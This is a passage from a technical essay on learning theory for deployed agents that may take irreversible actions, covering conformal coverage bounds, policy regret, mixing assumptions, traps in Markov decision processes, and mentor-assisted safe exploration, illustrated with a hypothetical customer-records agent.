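Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this instability is unavoidable. They require that on every data sequence, the number of errors differs from αT by at most a constant times T^(1−β). A higher β is stricter, and a β of 1 means that the gap may not grow at all, as with a constant step size. They then consider independent, identically distributed data and compare each method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and has an error rate of exactly α at every step. The cost is the expected number of steps on which one of the two methods makes an error and the other does not. The best method's cost grows in proportion to

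T^max(1/2, β).

When β is at most 1/2, the requirement does not make the total prediction error grow faster, because learning the distribution already adds error of order √T. When β is above 1/2, a stricter requirement makes predictions on well-behaved data less accurate.

Even an ideal method's error count varies by chance. With an α of 1 percent, the standard deviation of that count is about 10 over 10,000 steps and about 100 over a million. An ideal method would therefore rarely miss its expected count by more than 21 errors in the shorter run, but would often do so in the longer one. To stay within that limit, a method must sometimes include every possible outcome in its prediction to avoid an error, or include none to cause one.

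Gui and colleagues' method uses split conformal prediction and interferes in this way only when the next result could break the limit. It achieves the best possible growth rate, and in simulations of 250,000 steps it stayed closer to the ideal than adaptive conformal inference did under the same limits. They also allow separate limits for too many errors and too few, and the looser limit then determines the penalty. A firm that wants to prevent too many errors but does not mind too few can therefore avoid the extra penalty.

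Unexpected changes in the data create a different problem by making a forecaster's intervals wider than necessary. Srinivas gives an example with two sequences in which the intervals have to cover half of the points. In both sequences, the points in the first half lie between 0 and, say, 0.01. In the second half, they spread out over the whole range from 0 to 1 in one sequence and shrink to between 0 and 0.0001 in the other. If a forecaster covers the first half and the points then shrink, its intervals will be about 50 times wider than necessary, on average. If it skips the first half, it has to cover the second, and its intervals will be just as excessive if the points spread out.

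For small α, Srinivas shows that a forecaster can keep the intervals within a constant factor of the best fixed width, but only by making several times more errors than αT. Any method with this guarantee must make extra errors on some independent, identically distributed data, so no method can have the best guarantee for both arbitrary sequences and independent, identically distributed data.

### One of the 121 errors

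Like the guarantee from reset episodes, the bound of 121 errors applies to all kinds of request together. If 100 of the firm's 10,000 tasks are deletions, the software could underestimate the damage in all 100 and still stay within the bound.

Errors can concentrate like this for ordinary reasons. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with two possible answers that sometimes returns both. Returning both never counts as an error, so all the errors fall on the cases where it returns one answer, which are the cases people act on. If the overall error rate is 10 percent and the classifier returns one answer half the time, 20 percent of those single answers are wrong.

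Their remedy updates the threshold only on the selected cases, which gives a long-run bound for those cases alone. For the firm's 100 deletions, with the same settings as before, this bound is 1 + 21 = 22 errors. That improves on 100 but is still far too many if deletions are permanent.

A smaller α does not remove the problem. If the firm sets α to zero, the threshold rises after each error and never falls. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.05, the software can make at most 20 errors, however long it runs. But the method adjusts the threshold only after an error, so it can't prevent the first one. It can rule out every error only if the threshold starts at 1, and then it never gives a useful forecast.

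If the firm can repair the mistakes, 121 errors in 10,000 tasks may be an acceptable limit, and the firm can rely on it without knowing how customers respond to the agent. But when a single mistake would end the business, the firm needs to know the probability that it happens at all, and no bound on the average limits that probability. A single disaster affects the average less as T grows.

### Regret in a history that the agent created

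Learning theory can also judge an agent on an arbitrary sequence by comparing its total loss with that of the best of a set of simple alternatives, such as always taking the same action. The difference is the agent's regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent does almost as well per step as the best alternative in the long run. Many algorithms achieve this no matter what determines the losses. Whatever determines them is usually called the adversary, even if it isn't hostile.

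Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that this measure loses its meaning when losses depend on earlier actions. Let f_t(X₁, …, X_t) be the loss at step t after the actions X₁ to X_t. The ordinary regret compared with always choosing y is the expected sum over all steps of

f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y).

The second term replaces only the current action and keeps the history that the agent created. It describes an impossible situation in which the agent plays y while the world responds to what the agent really did. Arora and colleagues replace this term with the loss that the agent would have had if it had chosen y from the start. The resulting measure, policy regret, is the expected sum of

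f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(y, …, y).

Suppose that in its first task, an agent either overwrites a table or asks a human, each with probability one half. The first task has no loss. Each of the next 999 tasks has a loss of 1 if the agent overwrote the table and 0 if it asked, whatever it does later. The agent's expected loss is 499.5. Its ordinary regret is zero, because once the table is overwritten, changing any single later action doesn't change the loss. Its policy regret compared with always asking is 499.5.

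An agent stuck in a trap can therefore have a perfect score for ordinary regret. It can even improve its score by making all its options worse. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every option has a loss of 1 on the next round, and then keeps taking that action. Its losses keep growing, but its regret stops growing because the losses of the alternatives grow just as fast.

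Their lower bound is also based on the overwriting example. Any agent takes some first action with positive probability p, and an adversary can punish that first action, and no other, at every later step. The policy regret is then about pT, which grows in proportion to the number of steps T. An agent that always asks first would fail in the same way in a world where asking is punished, and before its first action it cannot tell which of the two worlds it is in. No algorithm can therefore guarantee low policy regret against every adversary with unlimited memory, meaning one whose losses may depend on the entire history of actions.

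Arora and colleagues obtained a positive result by limiting the memory. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent can take an ordinary algorithm and let it choose once per batch of τ steps, repeating the chosen action throughout the batch and reporting back only the average loss. If τ is larger than m, the effects of the previous batch have disappeared after the first m steps, and the remaining steps give a fair picture of the action. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J choices, the policy regret is at most

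τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term accounts for the m contaminated steps in each batch. Longer batches reduce this term but leave fewer choices to learn from. With the best batch length, the policy regret for a fixed set of actions grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average regret per step tends to zero. Arora and colleagues did not know whether this rate could be improved. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, found that a rate of about T^(2/3) is the best possible when each change of action adds a loss and the agent sees only the losses of its own actions. This setting requires a memory of only one step.

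A year of office work, taken here as 1,000 tasks, is short by these standards. With two actions and an m of 1, the recommended batch is about five tasks long, and the policy regret is at most about 425 out of a largest possible loss of 1,000. If an action's effects last for five tasks or more, these batches are too short for the theorem to apply.

Later research has kept the restriction. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) describes limiting the adversary's memory as a natural way around the lower bound. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an opponent who follows a fixed rule in responding to the agent's policies from the last m episodes. Once the agent has kept the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing. This setting allows much richer interaction within an episode, but it still limits how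 long a past policy can matter.

Bounded memory is much like eventual safety, since both assumptions limit how long a mistake can have consequences. Arora and colleagues make a similar comparison with an earlier result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that an agent can eventually learn to act well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. For the firm, the effects of even a repairable mistake may last too long. At about 20 tasks a week, a wrong merge that affects the agent's work from the second week to the thirtieth implies an m of about 540. Each batch would have to be longer than that, so the firm could complete only one in a year and would have nothing to compare it with. A deletion without a backup has no finite m.

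## Can one long run stand in for many independent episodes?

A single long run can replace many independent episodes if its probabilities stay the same over time and the effects of each task fade. Two tasks far enough apart then behave almost like separate trials, even without a reset between them. The guarantees for arbitrary sequences did not need these assumptions, but they only bounded an average over the whole run. With these assumptions, the firm can again bound the probability of an error on the next task.

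### A process that forgets

Let Z_t be what the firm records about task t, such as the request and the score. The process is stationary if every stretch of it has the same joint distribution, whenever it occurs:

(Z_t, …, Z_{t+m}) has the same distribution as (Z_{t+k}, …, Z_{t+k+m})

for all t, m and k. Tasks may still depend on each other, but the tenth month must follow the same probabilities as the third. A database that steadily fills up with the agent's own edits is not stationary.

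Mixing describes how fast the process forgets. The usual measure for conformal prediction compares the real process with one in which the future is an independent copy that knows nothing of the past:

β(τ) = total variation distance between (past, future) and (past, independent copy of the future),

where a gap of τ tasks separates the past from the future. If β(τ) is zero, the tasks on either side of the gap are independent. The process is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as the gap grows.

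Ergodicity means that averages over time approach averages over probability. For any bounded quantity f that the firm can compute from a task,

(f(Z₁) + … + f(Z_T)) / T → E[f(Z₁)]

as T grows. A stationary β-mixing process is always ergodic, but stationarity alone is not enough. In the earlier example of an agent that may have a hidden fault, the results are stationary, but any one history has a failure rate of either 0 or 100 percent. The same thing can happen in a Markov process with a fixed policy. A stationary distribution is one that a further step leaves unchanged, and Dai notes that a process can have more than one. If its states form two groups with no path between them, each group has its own, and the long-run average depends on where the run began.

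For a process that does forget, suppose the agent's notes are either right or wrong. Before each task, right notes have a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and the agent has a 9 percent chance of repairing wrong notes. In the long run, the notes are wrong for 10 percent of tasks. Knowing whether the notes are right now helps predict whether they will be right later, but this advantage shrinks by 10 percent with each task, and β(τ) = 0.18 × 0.9^(τ+1). That is 16 percent for neighboring tasks (τ = 0) and less than 0.1 percent across a gap of 50 (τ = 50).

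### Cutting a run into pieces

Blocking, an idea that goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927, uses this forgetting to prove guarantees. We cut the run into blocks and ignore every second one, which leaves gaps between the rest. The remaining blocks are nearly independent, and replacing them with truly independent ones changes any probability by at most about β for each gap. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) uses blocking to show that ordinary split conformal prediction nearly keeps its guarantee on stationary β-mixing data. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the user still calibrates on the whole run.

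One can also space out the data themselves, as Zheng and Proutiere (2024) do in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* by keeping one calibration case in every K. If the run is already stationary and the scoring rule comes from separate data, keeping m cases raises the error rate by at most 2m × β(K − 1). For an alpha of 1 percent, the firm needs at least 99 cases. In the example with the notes, keeping every hundredth task adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, but the firm has to wait for 9,900 tasks, or almost ten years. Keeping every fiftieth task halves the wait but raises the bound on the added error to 18 percentage points.

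Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, proved a much better bound for calibration on every case. With n calibration cases and a scoring rule fixed beforehand, the next case exceeds the threshold with probability at most

α + min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)].

Their proof cuts the run in two, deletes τ scores at the cut and swaps the two pieces, so that an earlier score moves into the last place. If the process is stationary and the scores on either side of the gap are close to independent, the swapped sequence has almost the same distribution as the original. The new score therefore behaves almost like a randomly chosen old one. The first term in the bound accounts for the deleted scores, which might have changed the ranks, and the second accounts for the remaining dependence.

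For the agent with unreliable notes, 1,000 consecutive tasks give a bound of 5.3 percent instead of 1 percent, with a gap of about 34 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the bound falls to about 1.65 percent. The first term in the earlier result by Oliveira and colleagues was of order √(τ/n), about 18 percent for the shorter run, compared with 3.4 percent in the new bound. Barber and Pananjady also constructed stationary processes whose actual loss, when alpha is small, is at least about a quarter of what the new bound allows, so no later proof can improve on it by much.

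Dependence between observations matters little when there are many of them and the dependence fades quickly. Zheng and Proutiere predicted minute-by-minute changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swedish krona, using a month of data (43,200 values) for calibration. They estimated that dependence shrank by a factor of 0.57 per minute, and both the ordinary and the thinned method reached their target. An office agent that does 1,000 tasks a year would take about 43 years to produce as many cases.

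### Errors that come in clusters

Even if each task has the right error rate, errors in a dependent run tend to cluster. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, worked out how much the share of errors then varies from one stretch of tasks to another. After n calibration cases, the share of errors in the next m has a standard error of about

σ √(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² adds up the covariances between errors at all distances in time.

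Suppose alpha is 10 percent and errors occur when the notes are wrong. With 1,000 tasks for calibration and 1,000 in the following year, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points in this process, compared with 1.3 if the tasks were independent. With independent tasks, a 20 percent error rate that year would be overwhelming evidence of a fault. In this process, it is less than two standard errors above the target and could easily be bad luck.

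In some processes, memory fades so slowly that σ² is infinite. Zhai and colleagues studied a family of such processes in which the error share may not follow a bell curve, even approximately. At one strength of memory in this family, halving the spread takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent cases.

Many of these results rely on β-mixing, including the recent bound for one-step forecasts in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026). Zhai and colleagues note that mixing can be hard to verify and can fail for simple processes. In their example, each value is the average of the previous value and a coin flip (0 or 1). A flip's influence halves at every step, but every earlier flip can still be read from the binary digits of the latest value, so the process never mixes. Their own bound instead depends on how much changing one random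 event affects later observations. It covers this example but is weak. With an alpha of 10 percent, it applies only above about 39,000 calibration cases, and even then it allows about 15 extra percentage points.

### A bet whose average misleads

Some quantities are not stationary even when every round follows the same rules. Suppose a player bets an entire balance each round, and a fair coin multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected balance grows by 5 percent a round and reaches about 131 times the original stake after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the balance by 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent per round. The median balance after 100 rounds is therefore 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the original stake.

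Only about 14 percent of players finish with more than they started with, and about 1 percent reach the mean. With the same coin and factors, 86 percent are ahead after 100 rounds if the stake goes back to one dollar before every round and the player keeps the winnings and covers the losses separately. A tester who runs many separate rounds would correctly find an average gain of 5 percent per round, but would be wrong to expect a continuing player's balance to grow at that rate.

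The mean of 131 is still correct, but it depends so heavily on a few very lucky players that a tester would need about two billion simulated runs of 100 rounds to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent. One long run is still informative in this example. The factors are independent and ergodic, so the average of their logarithms in a single long run would settle at about −0.053 and reveal the typical loss. The typical result also depends on the policy. A player who stakes only a quarter of the balance each round has a median of about 1.9 times the original amount after 100 rounds.

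The example applies to the firm only if damage multiplies, meaning that each bad record makes further bad merges more likely. The average year can then be very different from the typical year. If each wrong merge spoils just one pair of records, the damage is additive, and the average number of bad merges is a good guide to a year's total.

### When every state is within reach

Reinforcement learning has a related assumption for agents that are still looking for a good policy. A Markov decision process is communicating if, from every state, some policy can reach every other state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses the diameter D to measure how easily an agent can move between states. For any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average.

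Their algorithm starts without knowing the transition probabilities. For a process with S states and A actions per state, its regret after T steps is at most about

D S √(AT),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Like policy regret, this compares the agent with an optimal policy that follows its own history from the start. The diameter enters because exploring can take the agent into a bad state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, getting back costs at most about D on average. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per step eventually vanishes.

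That can take a very long time. Suppose a crude model of the firm's database has 100 states and five actions, and the longest recovery takes 200 tasks on average. Ignoring the extra factors, the bound does not fall below T, the most the agent could lose anyway, until after two billion tasks. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret much below √(DSAT). By the same rough calculation, no algorithm can guarantee much before 100,000 tasks, which is a century of the firm's work.

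If the agent can enter a state that it can never leave, the diameter D is infinite. The regret bound is then infinite too, so it doesn't show whether the agent will succeed or fail. Some one-way changes are harmless, and *REGAL* (2012) extends the theory to processes in which the agent leaves certain states for good whatever it does, such as an initial setup phase. It replaces the diameter with the span, which is roughly the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward of an optimal policy. This extension does not cover traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) counts the communicating assumption as one way of assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

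### A world that settles after deployment

The world's response to a deployed model can also settle into a stable pattern. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies this in a setting where people react to a model, as the bank's customers did earlier, and the effects of past models linger. If the population has distribution d and an institution publishes a model θ, the new distribution is Tr(d; θ), which depends on both d and θ.

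The condition for settling limits how strongly the response can depend on either. With W as the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, they require

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W(d, d′) + ε ‖θ − θ′‖

for all pairs of distributions and models. If ε is below 1 and the institution keeps the same model, the distance between any two starting populations shrinks by at least a factor of ε each round. The population therefore settles into a single distribution that depends only on the model. With an ε of 0.9, the influence of the starting point halves in about seven rounds.

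Retraining the model every round on the latest data requires a stricter condition,

ε (1 + s/c) < 1,

where s limits how fast the slope of the loss function can change and c is its minimum curvature. Brown and colleagues show why with a single number as the outcome. The next outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the current prediction. With squared error, s equals c, so retraining needs an ε below one half. If ε is 0.6 and the prediction stays at 1, outcomes settle at 4. But if the institution always predicts the last outcome, its predictions go from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing without limit. Waiting for outcomes to settle before each retraining does not help in this case, because the settled outcome is 2.5 plus 1.5 times the prediction, which also runs away.

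The world can settle into a bad state. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes all assumptions about how the population responds, even allowing it to respond to the entire history of models. The paper proves that any learning algorithm whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds produces a stable sequence of models, meaning that, in the long run, no fixed model would have done better on the data that this sequence produced. An agent that has overwritten a table can also meet this condition, since no later action would reduce its losses. The paper cites cases in which the stable solution is the one with the highest loss.

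The condition on ε also rules out permanent damage. If one of two copies of the firm's database lacks a record that nobody can restore, and the agent treats both copies the same way from then on, the difference between them never shrinks, so ε cannot be below 1. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response function exists or to determine how sensitive it is, and they recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements.

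### Slow forgetting and states nobody has seen

The firm can check part of this from its own records by comparing scores that are one, ten or 50 tasks apart and seeing how quickly the correlation fades. Zheng and Proutiere estimated the forgetting rate of the exchange rate this way. If scores 200 tasks apart are still clearly correlated, 1,000 tasks are too few to calibrate on. For processes with finitely many states, Zheng and Proutiere use an estimator with an error bound that needs only one run. But the bound gets worse as the rarest state gets rarer, and it assumes that the process can get from every state to every other.

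A year of data cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose the example with the notes has a third state, in which the database is corrupted beyond repair, and each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it. A year of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of passing without this corruption. In such a year the notes switch between right and wrong as before, so the firm would estimate the same forgetting rate and calculate the same bound of 5.3 percent. But in the only stationary distribution of this process, the database is corrupted with probability 1. The year's records describe only the period before the corruption, which lasts 10,000 tasks on average.

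Algorithms that explore have the same difficulty with good states. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an agent can take a reward of 1/2 at every step, or give it up for a chance ε of reaching a state where the reward is 1. After 1,000 failed attempts, ε may be zero, which makes the diameter infinite, or 0.001, which makes the diameter 1,000 and the attempts worthwhile. If ε is 0.001, 1,000 attempts will all fail 37 percent of the time. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) reports that no algorithm can find a tight upper bound on the span in finite time either. Its alternative is to estimate the diameter first, which works only if the process is communicating.

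More clean tasks help if the danger is the same in every task. By the rule of three, 10,000 tasks without corruption limit the probability of corruption to about 0.03 percent per task, at 95 percent confidence. But if the database becomes corrupted only when the archive disk is full, and the disk has never been full, those 10,000 clean tasks are equally likely whether or not the danger exists.

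## What can be proved when some actions cannot be undone?

If the first occurrence of a danger also ends the business, an agent cannot learn to avoid it from its own experience, however many tasks it completes safely. It needs knowledge from another source. Plaut and colleagues show why with a very small example they call Heaven or Hell.

### Two worlds with the same first step

An agent has two possible first actions. In world A, action 1 leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and action 2 leads to a state with a reward of 0. The agent cannot leave either state. World B is the same with the two actions swapped. The example goes back at least to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in which the first output determines whether the agent gets full credit forever or none.

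Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both. It ends up in the bad state with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. In that world, the expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2. An agent that chooses by coin flip ends up in the bad state half the time in either world, while one that always makes the same choice is certain to end up there in one of them.

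Waiting does not help either. Suppose a third action earns a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. The reward averaged over the two worlds is then 1/2 per step whatever the agent does, because an agent that has taken either of the other two actions gets 1 per step in one world and 0 in the other. The agent therefore still loses about T/2 in at least one world.

The customer-records agent would face this problem if its server had two cleanup commands, one that removes duplicate entries and one that erases the database and its backups, and the agent had no information about which was which.

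### What one reset buys

With a single reset, the agent can try action 1, see the reward, return to the start and then make the right choice. With more actions, it needs at most one trial of each, provided the results are not random. If a command erases the database only once in a thousand uses, one trial is too few and the rule of three applies again.

The trial must take place in an environment that contains the trap. Suppose that on the firm's test copy, both cleanup commands only write a line to a log file. A thousand trials would then give the same results in world A and world B. The agent would learn nothing about which world it was in, so the proof would still apply. Kosoy (2019) raises this problem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for spacecraft and surgery, where a simulation leaves out some details of the physical world.

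Even with a faithful test environment, long runs can require many resets. Certik (2026), in *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees*, studies test runs of up to D decisions that end at the first wrong one, hiding everything after it. The learner chooses from a class of yes-or-no rules with VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If the class contains rules that almost never fail, the learner needs about (d + 1)D/ε resets, up to constant and logarithmic factors, to find one that fails in at most a fraction ε of runs. For some classes, no learner can do much better. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and ε = 1 percent, this comes to about 1.1 million resets. The theorem assumes that the cases do not depend on the rule under test, so it does not cover agents that influence their own data.

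Dai treats a reset as an action the agent can choose, and counts the resets an algorithm uses to measure how safely it learns. A deployed agent may have to learn without any resets.

### Recoverable errors, prior knowledge and help

Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions that avoid the impossibility into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can ask for help.

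The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This assumption can take the form of resets, a communicating decision process, or a standard, such as ordinary regret, that evaluates the agent only from the position it has reached. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that an agent can satisfy one such standard, weak asymptotic optimality, by entering traps.

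A stricter version of this standard can force an agent into danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents guaranteed to approach the best result still possible from wherever they are, in every environment a computer could simulate. To rule out a hidden opportunity, such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

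Prior knowledge can be a list of forbidden actions, a policy known to be safe, or a map of which states each action can lead to. The methods in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), for example, require such a map, but not the probability of reaching each state. In Heaven or Hell, the map would show that neither action can be undone, though not which one is good.

Kosoy argues that nobody can avoid traps without some prior knowledge. A person who can do a task already has this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Letting the agent ask the person questions is one way to transfer it.

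### Always keeping a way home

A cautious agent can refuse to go anywhere it might not return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly. The agent assigns probabilities to possible transition rules, which describe how the world works. Its policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ when the experiment ends at a random time.

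The definition requires a single return policy that works well on average over the belief, which is stricter than requiring that some way back exists. Suppose the firm's agent can move records into an archive, where one of two commands restores them and the other erases them. If each command is equally likely to be the right one, a way back certainly exists, but the agent finds it only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of policies, not of single states or actions. An action with a small risk may be acceptable once but ruinous if the agent keeps repeating it.

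Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The stricter condition keeps the agent safe but may stop it from exploring places it could have visited safely. In experiments that included a simulated Martian landscape, the method explored better than standard ones and could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

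*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related method that starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It predicts the safety of new states from similar ones, and visits a new state only if that state is predicted to be safe and has a way back to the earlier safe set.

These methods rule out opportunities as well as risks. In Heaven or Hell, the rule that the agent must keep a way back forbids both actions, because the agent can't return from either place. The 2012 guarantee also depends on how accurate the belief is. If the designers wrongly give a ruinous transition a probability of almost zero, the agent can satisfy the condition and still crash.

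### Handing the decision to somebody else

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and what the advisor would do. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current belief and, for a stretch of time, follows the policy that would be best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates, unless it has already discarded the drawn hypothesis and can find another action that passes the check.

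The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. In Heaven or Hell, the two hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the agent delegates its first step and ends up in heaven. The advisor must also have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. It may otherwise be quite bad, so the agent can become much better than its advisor.

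Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The bound on the share of possible reward it loses shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Planning 16 times as far ahead halves the bound on the loss and doubles the number of delegations. But the bound on the loss also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, in proportion to N^(3/2). Even if we ignore all the other factors, the bound is useless until the planning horizon exceeds N⁶ steps, which is a million steps for ten hypotheses. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

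In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow an infinite list of world-models, in which the future can depend on the entire past. Their agent keeps the models it believes most, adding them in order until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent. It picks the policy with the best worst case among these models. It asks a mentor to act if the mentor might do considerably better, or if every option has a worst case of zero.

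The safety proof uses the same kind of twin worlds as Heaven or Hell. For any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of the last backup, take the true world-model and change it so that all rewards are zero once E has happened. No observation so far can tell this twin from the truth, so the agent's belief in the twin stays in a fixed ratio to its belief in the truth. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models that the agent considers, and any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

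1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the ratio of its belief in the twin to its belief in the truth. The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognize it.

However, they also don't know c or w. If w is 1 percent and c is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor a question falls to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models. Still, the result is a striking existence proof that an agent can be cautious about unforeseen disasters and perform well in the long run.

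### The total chance of a catastrophe

A low average risk does not rule out a single catastrophe, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bounds the total risk instead. Let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that action a in situation s avoids a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The product of these values over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. As T grows, regret should go to zero and the agent should ask for help in a shrinking share of steps.

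To learn without trying things, the agent has to transfer the mentor's answers from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization:

|μ_t(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ_t(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖.

Here πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, L is a constant, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two situations, each described by n numbers. If the mentor would merge two entries in one situation, merging in any situation close to it is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do there.

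This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the range of situations into many small sections and choose the right action in each by a separate coin flip, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. For example, if the agent faces a million tasks across 10,000 sections, asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1, at least nine in ten sections never get a question, and the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

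The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the situations to be smooth, which means that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely at any step as under some fixed baseline distribution. The other version allows any sequence of situations but requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. In both versions, the agent's total regret goes to zero at a rate of about T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic and other factors.

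### Earning reward without resets

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that gets only one attempt can also earn a high reward, with regret and the number of questions it asks both growing more slowly than T. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues show that it can, even with infinitely many states. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

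The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action and keeps a record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked the mentor. It searches this record for the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance is more than ε, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and adds the case to the record. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. When the record is empty, the distance counts as infinite, so the agent always starts by asking the mentor. In familiar situations, it also asks at random with probability k/T to keep the learning algorithm up to date.

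The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that sees the mentor's answer after every step and makes about d log T mistakes, where d is the dimension of the class. In the first reduction, the learner sees only the answers to the roughly k random questions, and the number of mistakes rises to roughly (T/k) d log k.

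The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar situations. The agent can now make a mistake only within distance ε of a case in which the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

In the third reduction, the algorithm stays the same, but the goal changes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward, or regret, into two parts. One comes from taking worse actions in the states the agent visits, and the other from visiting worse states than the mentor would. They bound the second part by treating a move into worse states as the catastrophe. Departing from the mentor's path can lose the agent at most the reward of all T steps, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk.

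Suppose a single number describes each situation, so n is 1, and take 10,000 steps. The recommended settings are

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)),

which give 1,000 random questions and a distance of 0.01. If we leave out logarithms and constants, the agent makes about ten mistakes, each of which adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. The total added risk is then 10 percent, and the expected loss is at most 1,000 out of a possible reward of 10,000. Both the regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from these omitted factors.

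### The price of ten dimensions

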